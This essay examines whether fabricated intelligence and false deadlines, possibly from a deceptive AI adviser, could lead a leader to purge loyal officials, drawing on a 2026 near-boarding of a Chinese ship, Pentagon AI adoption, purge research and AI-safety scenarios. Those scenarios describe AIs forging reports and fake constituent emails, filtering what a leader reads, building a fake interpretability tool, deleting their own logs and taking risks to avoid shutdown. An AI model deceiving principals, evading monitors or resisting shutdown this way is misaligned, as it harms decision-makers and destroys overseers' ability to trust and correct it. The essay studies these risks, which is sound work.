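# Manipulating decision-makers through fabricated intelligence and manufactured urgency

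## What a false warning is and how it reaches a leader

Political leaders depend on other people to tell them about threats. A false warning is a report of a threat that does not exist. Some false warnings are honest errors, and others come from people who want the leader to act, sometimes by removing colleagues, officers or whole institutions from power. Hitler in 1934 and Stalin in 1937 each destroyed part of his own leadership on the charge that it was plotting against him. Governments now also use AI systems to gather, summarise and judge information. A system that does this for a decision-maker is an AI adviser, and the question is whether a deceptive one could lead to such a removal.

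Suppose an adviser comes to a president on a Monday evening and tells her that the general who commands the capital's garrison, a man she has trusted for ten years, will try to overthrow her on Thursday. The adviser says that two battalions already have their orders, and that she must not ask the general or his staff about it, because he would hear of it within the hour and strike at once. The adviser recommends arresting him that night, together with forty officers close to him.

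Suppose there is no plot. If someone forged the battalions' orders for her to see, she has *fabricated intelligence*, a report or document made to deceive the person who receives it. If the orders are real but belong to an exercise that nobody mentioned to the analyst, she has *misread intelligence*, real information from which someone has inferred a false threat. The Thursday date is *manufactured urgency*, a false or exaggerated deadline that makes checking seem too dangerous. Because she has to decide before she can test the story, it is an *unverifiable claim* for her.

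Whether a claim is unverifiable in this sense depends on the clock. Given a month, she could probably find out what the battalions were doing, and the deadline takes the month away. The remark about alerting the general goes further, because it puts a price on even the quick checks. (It only covers checks that run through him or his friends, though. Nobody alerts him by counting the fuel that the army's depots issued this week.)

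The arrests would be a *purge*, which is the removal of many people from an institution at once for alleged disloyalty, whether by dismissal, arrest or killing. They would also be a *consolidating decision*, one that removes rivals or checks and leaves more power with whoever takes it. Closing a court can also be a consolidating decision, even without a purge. If the president has wanted the general gone for years, the warning is a *pretext*, whether or not she believes it. A pretext is a claimed reason for an act that someone wanted on other grounds.

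### From the event to the decision

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in *ai and expertise*. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot be present where other people plot. A president, for example, cannot sit in the officers' mess to listen for a plot. The information that reaches her has passed through several people, and it can go wrong at each step.

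A false warning begins with a real event or an invented one. Battalions often move for routine reasons, and a movement that fits a coup usually fits an exercise just as well. The report of it then comes from a source, such as a clerk who says he saw the orders, an intercepted call, or a photographed page. The clerk may have a grudge, want money, or be repeating what a friend told him. A forger would naturally work at this stage too, because the people who handle a document later tend to spend more effort on what it means than on whether it is genuine.

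The analyst has only fragments and is tempted to fill the gaps with the story that everyone already fears. Somebody then summarizes the analysis on one page for the president, and doubts are the easiest thing to cut. For example, "one informant of unknown reliability claims" becomes "sources indicate", and three reports that all go back to the same informant look like three confirmations. Facts that would stop an attack can also be left out. The Decoder reported that the US military, while using AI to choose thousands of targets, missed a note identifying one of them as a school. In the same article, retired general Jack Shanahan said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

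The leader's history and tiredness then affect how she reads the page, and often only the adviser is in the room with her. Her decision can go wrong even if she only half believes the warning. She may think she must either arrest forty-one people or do nothing, when she could also spend Thursday somewhere else.

A case from 2026 shows most of this chain, with an AI system in the middle of it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war between the United States and Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

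Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the operation, when aircraft were already in the air. They then learned how the analyst had made it and called the operation off.

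In the terms above, this was misread intelligence. The ship and its manifest were real, and the false threat came in at the analyst's step. The formatting then made things worse by making a chatbot's guess look like a document that commanders are used to trusting. The officers preparing the boarding apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

The outline of the story is credible, but the details could still change. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's reporting, in which four anonymous people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them spoke of armed personnel preparing to board, and two spoke of aircraft in the air. One called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot test that judgement. US Central Command, which runs American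 forces in the region, had not replied to a request for comment when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared. Three senior Democratic senators then asked for inspector-general investigations, in a letter that attributes the report's distribution to the Pacific branch. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure.

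### Why purges suit this kind of manipulation

The warning about the general is safer for a manipulator than the warning about the ship, because acting on it destroys the best test of whether it was true. A boarding party would have opened the ship's hold and known by evening. Once the general is arrested, nobody can see what he would have done on Thursday. If Thursday passes quietly, the president can credit the arrests, but it would have passed just as quietly if the general was innocent.

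Secrecy also makes a false warning hard to disprove before the supposed event. A competent plot leaves few traces, so a lack of traces is weaker evidence against one than against most other claims, and a determined adviser can even present it as a sign of the plotters' skill. The adviser can fit almost any innocent fact into the story this way. That should make the president more suspicious, but it may not on a Monday evening with three days to go.

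The general is best placed to explain the two battalions, followed by his staff, but they are the people on the list. Once the president takes the accusation seriously, their denials are what she would expect from plotters. Officials who are not on the list learn from what happens to those who are. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a run of firings and revoked security clearances is teaching staff at the American intelligence agencies that they keep their jobs by keeping quiet. If that is right, a first round of removals makes the next false warning easier to pass along, because fewer people will say that it looks wrong.

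A purge is also hard to undo, even if the president dismisses generals rather than having them shot. She could in principle reinstate a dismissed general, but by then another officer has his command and a strong incentive to keep believing in the plot.

### Three ways an AI adviser can pass on a false warning

Suppose the adviser on Monday evening is an AI system, or an aide reading from its output. It could end up warning the leader of a nonexistent plot in three ways.

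A false warning may be a mistake, like the chatbot's error about the ship. Nobody planned the error or is trying to hide it, so a second analyst who goes back to the original documents has a fair chance of finding it, which is roughly what happened before the boarding.

Someone may have caused the false warning deliberately. A rival of the general could plant a forged order among the files that the system processes. The system may then produce a false warning even though it works exactly as its builders intended. A foreign service could tamper with the system itself, or an official could write its instructions so that it reports certain officers as disloyal. It helps to ask who had access to the system and its files, and who gains if the general is removed.

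The system may also be a *deceptive AI*, which here means an AI system that produces false beliefs in people because those beliefs serve a goal it is pursuing. It need not be malicious or conscious to do this. The general might, for example, be the one senior official who wants the system switched off, while the system's task goes better if it stays on. Asking the same system for more detail would then be no check on its first answer, because the further answers would serve the same goal and might well be more persuasive.

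The three kinds of false warning look alike to the president. She sees a page about two battalions and a date, and she can't tell from its wording or its level of confidence which kind she has. In the case of the ship, CNN's sources described a plain error, not tampering or a system with an aim of its own.

The political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026) would reject this vocabulary. In *Computer says, "war"*, they argue that a language model that produces false information has not made a mistake, because its designers built it to predict the next symbol, not to seek the truth. They also see the danger in leaders who mistake an imitation of judgement for judgement and hand over responsibility, rather than in systems that escape human control. Their first point reasonably describes how these models produce text, but it changes little for the president. For her purposes, a warning is mistaken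 if it is false and nobody meant it to be. Their second point is harder to accept as a general rule. Researchers can test from a system's behaviour whether it creates false beliefs because they serve its goal, without deciding whether it has judgement.

### How far AI already stands between information and commanders

The analyst with the chatbot was not unusual. The US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other feeds on one map. It also marks possible targets, ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen.

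According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before it. A single officer approving all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Many people share the work, and human analysts remain responsible for validating what the software labels. But in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison is usually cited as a measure of efficiency, but it also means that about a hundredth as many people are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

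Much of Maven's work is finding vehicles and buildings in pictures, which a sceptical officer can also look at. Language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out possible courses of action, according to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS. In a survey of military systems in *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note that vendors also advertise language models for writing concise briefings and draft reports. They warn against applying criticisms of one type of system to another, which matters here because a wrongly labelled truck is a different problem from a wrong paragraph about what a general intends. The false warning in the president's case is the second kind of problem, so it falls in the analyst's and summariser's steps, where language models are starting to be used.

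*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that Maven brought information to senior commanders in Iran within minutes, where it used to take hours or days. Maven's effect on accuracy is disputed. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, all of them legitimate. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian deaths. Experiments can measure whether officers trust such systems too much.

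Outside targeting, the Pentagon has been giving nearly all its staff access to general-purpose chatbots. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in a speech on 12 January 2026 to put the world's leading models "on every unclassified and classified network" in the department. Testing is one way somebody might discover that a model misidentifies cargo, but Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, says that Hegseth now counts delays from testing and evaluation among the "operational risks", and that a special team may waive any requirement that is not in statute.

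Hegseth said in the speech that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI website, that same month, but it did not arrive until 31 August. It came with a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work that OpenAI built to serve more than three million staff. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that users can now get a first, second and third opinion, counting Google's Gemini, which was already there. This helps if one model has made a mistake, but much less if all three are reading the same forged order. When the site launched in December 2025, some staff doubted a message and found confirmation elsewhere. Fortune (2026) recounts that they feared a cyberattack until they saw a memo and videos from Hegseth.

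Intelligence agencies are also adopting AI. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, and says Ellis expects AI "co-workers" to be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis also said, in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), that these assistants would not do the analysts' thinking for them, though the agency plans for staff eventually to run teams of AI agents.

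Erskine and Miller argue that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, by collecting and analyzing intelligence, and that it will soon have a more direct role. Where AI only advises, they expect human leaders to still make the final decision. All these uses concern foreign enemies, and none involves an AI system warning a leader about a colleague. But analysts can use the same general-purpose drafting tools to report on a ship's cargo or the movements of one of the leader's own generals.

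## The view that an AI adviser could deceive a leader into a purge

Several writers on AI safety think that a capable AI adviser could get a leader to turn on loyal colleagues, even without extraordinary powers of persuasion. They argue from invented scenarios, and none of them cites a real case of an AI system deceiving a leader into a purge.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the most detailed version of this view. It appeared in early 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Its author had run tabletop exercises that accompany *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At one point in the exercise, AI systems outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, and the players must decide how persuasive such systems would be. The author thinks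 most players underestimate how persuasive they would be.

### The politician and the adviser

In the essay, an AI system tries to convince a busy politician that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. It makes the claim directly, and over the next month other evidence seems to support it. His chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. The AI fabricates a think-tank report whose compelling graphs make the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions look consistently misguided. The politician also receives many emails from constituents who want action on the issue the adviser told him to ignore, though some of these constituents do not exist. When he asks the AI for evidence against its claim, it gives him the worst counterarguments available.

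The leader believes the AI mainly because it has been right before. It once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, he dismissed them, and his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping him recover. His trust is partly reasonable, but good advice about infrastructure is better evidence of competence than of honesty, because a system that planned to deceive him later would also have reason to advise him well now.

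The AI also controls much of what the leader reads. It sorts and summarises his information, so it can drop an article that defends the adviser or describe it unfairly. The author suspects that such a system could often deceive him without lying outright, by stressing some facts and leaving out others, but admits to not having given a strong justification for this.

By the time the politician has to decide, six other sources support the accusation, and all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. They are *correlated sources*, which seem separate but share an origin or make the same mistakes. Suppose he initially sees a 2% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would raise the chance to about 57%, but six that only repeat one another should raise it to about 4%.

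A politician who checks everything his AI tells him also works more slowly than rivals who don't, and the author expects those rivals to win. In *AI 2027*, too, people who refuse to use the AI lose out to rivals who use it. A politician therefore has a reason to keep trusting his AI even though he knows it is sometimes wrong. The author doubts that most politicians would agonise over the accusation or try to find out whether it was a lie, since it would look like the AI's earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

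Nothing in this story is urgent. The president who hears on Monday that her general will strike on Thursday can't check in time, whereas the politician has a month. The month doesn't help him much, because most of the sources he would check lead back to the AI. A manipulator with that much control over the evidence could do without a false deadline. But gaining that control is harder than framing the general, which requires one forged order. The AI in the essay has to work through a think tank and an inbox without anyone noticing.

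The story also ends with the loss of one adviser, which is not a purge. In the comments under the essay, the author suggested that many such decisions might together be catastrophic even if no single one is. One dismissal could lead to a purge in this way, since each removal leaves fewer people to question the next accusation.

### Slow governments, stubborn people and the truth

One of the three objections the essay answers is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to matter. The author replies that they are already adopting it, and cites Hegseth's promise to put leading models on every Pentagon network. A candidate to lead Canada's New Democratic Party, or his staff, used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit while he was campaigning against job losses from AI. A commenter added that a British police force had banned Israeli football fans from a match partly because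 of an earlier visit that an AI had invented. These examples show that officials use AI and sometimes act on its errors, but none involves an official asking a chatbot whether a colleague is loyal.

People also resist claims they have reasons to doubt, but the author argues that most of their reasons will favour the AI, whatever it claims. People tend to believe a source that has been useful, that they hear from often, that they regard as an authority and that those around them believe. They also like claims that benefit them or fit what they already think, and an AI that knows them well can frame its claims accordingly. The author concedes that an AI would have the most trouble with people who are actively suspicious and try to verify what it tells them, but expects that most officials won't make that effort.

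This reply works better for the politician, who risks losing a useful adviser, than for the president. If she arrests forty-one officers on a false charge, she weakens her own army and may provoke the coup she fears, so she has a much stronger reason to check the charge.

The remaining objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The accused adviser will protest, or a second AI will contradict the first. The author points out that tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. That example is weak because the executives profited from the claim, while the politician gains nothing by being wrong about his adviser. The author makes a better point about the adviser's protest, which is that an adviser who defends himself to the politician offers one argument against the many that the politician has already accepted.

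A second AI would need both the motive and the opportunity to expose the first. Even then, the politician might simply side with a favourite, or attribute the disagreement to the mistakes these systems make. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario whose author worked with the AI Futures Project, the US government orders two rival AI systems to test each other for hidden goals. The deceptive one has already removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to the honest one's most suspicious behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president nevertheless shuts down the deceptive system, because it is more likely than not to be working against its makers. In China, experts ask their own AI to help interpret the same results, without knowing that it is the deceptive system's ally. They lean towards thinking that the Americans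 shut down the better-behaved system.

The president in that story doesn't need proof, because he is deciding whether to keep using a machine. Applying the same standard to the general would be disastrous. A leader who removed every officer who seemed more likely than not to be disloyal would be very easy to manipulate, because someone could make an officer look disloyal.

### Why one leader may be enough

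*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that persuasion becomes easier as power becomes more concentrated. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, an AI has to influence only the leaders, because they can influence everyone under them. An AI trying to have the general removed would not have to convince the army, as long as the president could order the arrest and expect others to obey.

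Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a one in five chance of convincing any given official that the general is a traitor. If the president decides alone, the deception succeeds one time in five, but if she and two ministers must all agree, and each judges independently, it succeeds one time in 125. If all three read briefings from the same AI, their errors will tend to coincide and the chance moves back towards one in five.

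Bengio and colleagues also discuss the AI's risk of getting caught. People differ in how easily they can be persuaded, and every failed attempt may reveal part of the plan. An AI could reduce the risk by first earning a person's trust, then nudging them only when they are already choosing between two options. It might accept more risk if it knew its operators were about to shut it down or replace it. This would apply if the general is the official who wants the adviser switched off.

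Their example is a dictator whom an AI persuades to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. That is closer to a bargain than a deception. The dictator may understand what he is doing and be wrong only about what the AI will do afterwards. The example supports the claim that one person is enough, but it is weaker evidence that this person would believe in an invented plot.

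### A rival country as the deadline

In *AI 2027*, the urgency comes from competition with China. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has evidence that its best AI is working against it, while its Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The system then designs a successor, Agent-5, which by early 2028 is a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. Agent-5 makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would make its members stop using it. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

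In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build new weapons, including some that would enable a nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist them will be ready within a few months. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop and give Agent-5 a larger role in the military. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems are making the same argument about the United States.

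This can work even if the Chinese threat is real. Each country arms in response to its AI's claims about the other, so by 2029 both do have many new weapons. A leader who sent a spy to check would find that her adviser had been right. The president's case is different because arresting an innocent general does not make him guilty, though it might push other officers into a real plot.

"AI 2027" only partly supports the idea of a purge. Agent-5 considers pushing events towards a crisis as a pretext for an open coup, but decides against it because people might still manage to switch it off. It prefers ordinary lobbying and small favours. Other people ignore and discredit its critics, but nobody arrests them. "AI 2027" says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its summary says the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to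 spread its use further, which is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". On that account, the AI gave officials a reason they were already partly looking for.

The AI 2027 team has changed its timelines more than once. When it published the scenario, it thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but 2027 was not its median forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic by 1.7 times, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or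 governments deliberately slow down, and they call for a pause or a slower pace. If they are right, leaders may have advisers as capable as those in the essay quite soon, but the forecast does not cover whether those advisers would want a general arrested.

### What the view assumes

The LessWrong essay openly assumes the worst on several points. Its AI is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because someone, such as a foreign state, tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty. Its makers can't easily train this out. Different AI systems collude, and nobody has put safeguards in place, though the essay proposes several. Anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect some leaders to be deceived, particularly since the AI can fail many times and people have to stay alert throughout. The scenarios do show that the deception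 could work through ordinary channels, such as summaries and reports, without superhuman eloquence.

Testing can partly show how much AI systems tend towards such behaviour. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, lists "leadership manipulation" among 20 types of risky behaviour. The study defines this as identifying key decision-makers and tailoring messages to get them to loosen safety measures, speed up deployment or grant the system more permissions. One warning sign is that the system gives different people different information, for example by playing down safety objections to an executive while appearing to comply with the safety engineers. The list doesn't mention purges, but removing an official who objects would serve any of those three aims.

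Kumarage and colleagues put leadership manipulation in the same category as building trust to exploit it and controlling what people see. They tested 11 openly available models on invented situations. A single AI judge flagged behaviour from this category in 18% of the relevant situations for the best model and 85% for the worst. Each test was one exchange, so the figures can't show whether a model would spend months gaining a politician's trust before deceiving him.

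The best challenge to the essay came from a commenter who compared AI systems with human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. Democracies have survived those advisers, and the commenter expected much the same from AI unless leaders became unable to follow the issues and had to defer to it on nearly everything. The author replied that human advisers have done limited damage because they could not influence many other decision-makers and leaders still did the important thinking themselves. An AI that was both adviser and executive assistant would change both conditions.

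The commenter largely accepted this for the most capable systems, but wanted to call the problem a "temptation to defer" instead of persuasion. That name fits the essay's story better, because the politician goes wrong long before the accusation, when he stops hearing from people who get their information from sources other than the AI adviser.

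## The views that leaders are hard to deceive, or need no deceiving

A leader who defers to an AI about roads and budgets may still refuse to defer about her own survival. Singer (2026), who writes about the future of war, makes a similar argument in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. The essay is about nuclear weapons, but much of its argument is about how politicians treat the decisions they care about most.

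Singer is responding to studies in which language models make the leader's decisions. In one, from King's College London, models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He thinks such results have little bearing on real wars, because no politician would hand over a launch decision or blindly follow a machine's advice about it. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and he doubts they would defer to an AI even about a Supreme Court nomination. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, since neither would have considered giving it that authority. Autocrats guard such decisions even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

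The arrest of a general looks like the same kind of decision. The president has known him for ten years, and she would weigh a page about two battalions against everything she has seen him do. An AI adviser would be new, and she would also hear from a defence minister, a police chief and her own party, who want different things from her and would be glad to prove one another wrong. If she has been in office for long, people have probably brought her rumours of plots before, and most came to nothing.

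But the comparison with nuclear weapons has two weaknesses. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and rebuilding the launch system around an AI would be slow, expensive and public, while arresting a general takes a phone call. More importantly, Singer is describing leaders who surrender a decision or follow advice "contrary to their own judgment", whereas the president on Monday evening uses her own judgement on false facts. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that AI-made fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

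Leaders may learn from such episodes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI's risks will make decision-makers more careful about where they rely on it, for example in early warning of an attack. A commander who remembers the Chinese ship might now ask who wrote a report, but only if he already suspects that a machine was involved.

### Persuading people against their own interests

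The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that an AI could talk a leader into a purge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at some tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

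They are right that self-interest matters. In the persuasion tests they criticise, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others risked no more than giving a £20 bonus to charity. A president who arrests the commander of her capital's garrison risks her office and possibly her life, so success in those tests is poor evidence that an AI could get her to do it.

But when an adviser invents a coup, the leader thinks the arrest will save her, so the adviser isn't persuading her to act against her interests as she sees them. The prediction applies more naturally to an AI that tries to talk her into resigning. It also only compares AI with trained humans, and a trained human can forge an order. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, an AI at that limit would be as dangerous as a skilled human schemer and much cheaper to employ.

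The prediction about forecasting now looks wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes people whose AI systems make money on prediction markets. One of them claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% and to have beaten two prediction markets by similar margins, and Alexander believes them. The failed forecasting prediction is only a weak reason to distrust the supposed limit on persuasion, because a system can be very good at predicting elections without being able to turn a president against an old friend.

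Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before they give it important work. This should remove systems that are clumsy or take instructions too literally. It works much less well against a deceptive AI, which has every reason to behave well on the small tasks.

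Narayanan and Kapoor are aware of this problem, and call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a system's internals, which nobody can do with a human spy, and better AI also helps to detect deception. If a deceptive system gets through anyway, existing institutional safeguards, such as financial controls and safety rules, should limit the damage. That is plausible for a bank, but fewer safeguards protect a general whom the president can dismiss with one signature. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is classified.

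Their later writing makes the argument more conditional. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. If Curlee is right that firings are teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet, one of the institutions that should contradict a false warning is getting worse at it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the whole framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, whereas *AI 2027* predicts something like it soon.

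### A leader who never asks an AI

A president who never uses a chatbot may still read text written by one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the two focus on the most cautious institutions, although the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. On this account, politicians consult AI much as they consult staffers, and often do so indirectly, through staffers who have used it.

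The essay's most striking example is the tariffs Donald Trump announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that an AI had plausibly determined the rates, because the arithmetic made little sense but matched what four popular chatbots recommended. The government denied this and would not say who had done the calculation. The match is some evidence that an AI was involved, but an official could have found the same simple formula without help. If an aide did get it from a chatbot, one short session was enough to put an AI's answer in front of a president who hadn't asked for it.

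The best reply to the claim that an AI is only one voice among several is that the other voices may rely on the same AI. The defence minister, the police chief and the party secretary all have staff who write their briefings. If the staff all use the same system, the three are correlated sources, and the president won't know it unless she finds out who or what wrote the first draft of each briefing.

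Suspicion also protects leaders less than it seems to. A president who distrusts everyone may be quite easy to convince that a loyal general is a traitor, because the accusation fits what she already half believes.

### A leader who wants the general gone

So far the president has been trying to find out the truth. But if she has wanted the general gone for years, nobody needs to deceive her, and the forged order is meant for other people. The officers who will arrest him and the ministers who will have to defend the arrests must believe it, or at least be able to say afterwards that they did.

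Narayanan and Kapoor have some sympathy with this view. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends, which can include undermining democracy, than about AI pursuing its own goals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that people who want to misuse AI don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt it. For example, a minister who wants a forged order can make one on a laptop.

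Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out the view in most detail. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and civil servants can leak an illegal order or carry it out badly. The report describes three ways very capable AI could remove this check on their power.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. A president might lawfully insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what the robots should do when the commander-in-chief breaks the law. Someone could also build AI that seems to serve the army but is secretly loyal to, say, the head of the company that made it. And a few people could keep the best AI to themselves, which would give them far better planning, hacking and persuasion than anyone who might stop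 them. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, and in April 2025 its authors thought existing systems were nowhere near that.

In most of the report's scenarios, someone other than the leader is deceived. In one, a head of state has his AI carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and frame a foreign power, then claims emergency powers. In another, a group of officers hacks the AI system that most of the military uses for advice. The system tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support, so nobody resists. The report also suggests that a military leader could use AI to write justifications that convince the army's own AI systems that his orders are lawful.

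Forged justifications and replacing people with machines can both make such a plot more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty people have to cooperate in arresting the general and his officers, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and warning him. The chance that nobody warns him is only about 36%. A convincing forged order that cuts each person's chance of refusing to 1% raises this to about 82%. Replacing fifteen of the twenty with obedient machines, without any forgery, raises it to about 77%. A leader with enough loyal machines would hardly need a pretext, so forged evidence matters most while people still have to carry out the orders.

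Secret loyalties fit this view less well. Even if the president already wants the general gone, she can be wrong about who is helping her. If her AI adviser is secretly loyal to the general's rival, it is deceiving her, and she may carry out a purge for someone else's benefit. Davidson and colleagues also point out that a would-be dictator might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal to him. The AI could take power from him after his coup succeeds.

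### When rulers purge

Political scientists can test part of this. If leaders purge because they fear a coup, purges should be most common when a coup is most likely, as many scholars expected. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues the opposite, because a purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999, the army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

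Sudduth models this as a game between a dictator and the officers who could remove him. The dictator first chooses the size of a purge, *c*, where zero means no purge. The officers can respond with a coup, which succeeds with probability *p*₁, or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and a later coup would succeed with probability *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The dictator must then give them enough money or power to make a coup not worth trying. The officers therefore accept the purge as long as a coup would be at least as likely to succeed later as now, which means *c* is no larger than *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

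Say the officers have a 20% chance of success this year and would have a 50% chance next year if the dictator left them alone. He can then purge up to *c* = 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 20%. The officers gain nothing by striking now, so they wait. If instead their chance is 50% now and 20% next year, they will strike now whatever he does, and a purge only adds to his costs. A dictator should therefore purge when his rivals are temporarily weak, provided the purge costs no more than it saves him in buying them off.

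To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Officers are weak just after a successful coup, because everyone has seen how many armed men support the new ruler. Sudduth found that rulers who took power in a coup faced less risk of another one at first, and purged more in this period than later. In Sudan, for example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three officers from the group that had put him there. One of them attempted a coup, which failed when other officers refused to join.

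Sudduth, writing as Koga in an earlier doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that a failed coup can create a similar opportunity to purge. The ruler has just shown that he can survive, and he has a real plot to point to. Rulers may also have reasons to purge that don't depend on a plot. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing powerful officers shows other opponents that the regime can find and remove them, which may deter unrest.

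These findings favour the view that rulers purge when they can, but they don't show that the rulers weren't deceived. Sudduth measures the actual likelihood of a coup, while a false warning changes only how likely the leader thinks it is. A ruler whose officers are weak could still believe that they are about to strike. The data can't separate real threats from perceived ones, because Sudduth counts removals of officers who had planned a coup together with removals of officers whom the ruler merely suspected. Both sides in the game also know the true odds, so neither can be deceived about them.

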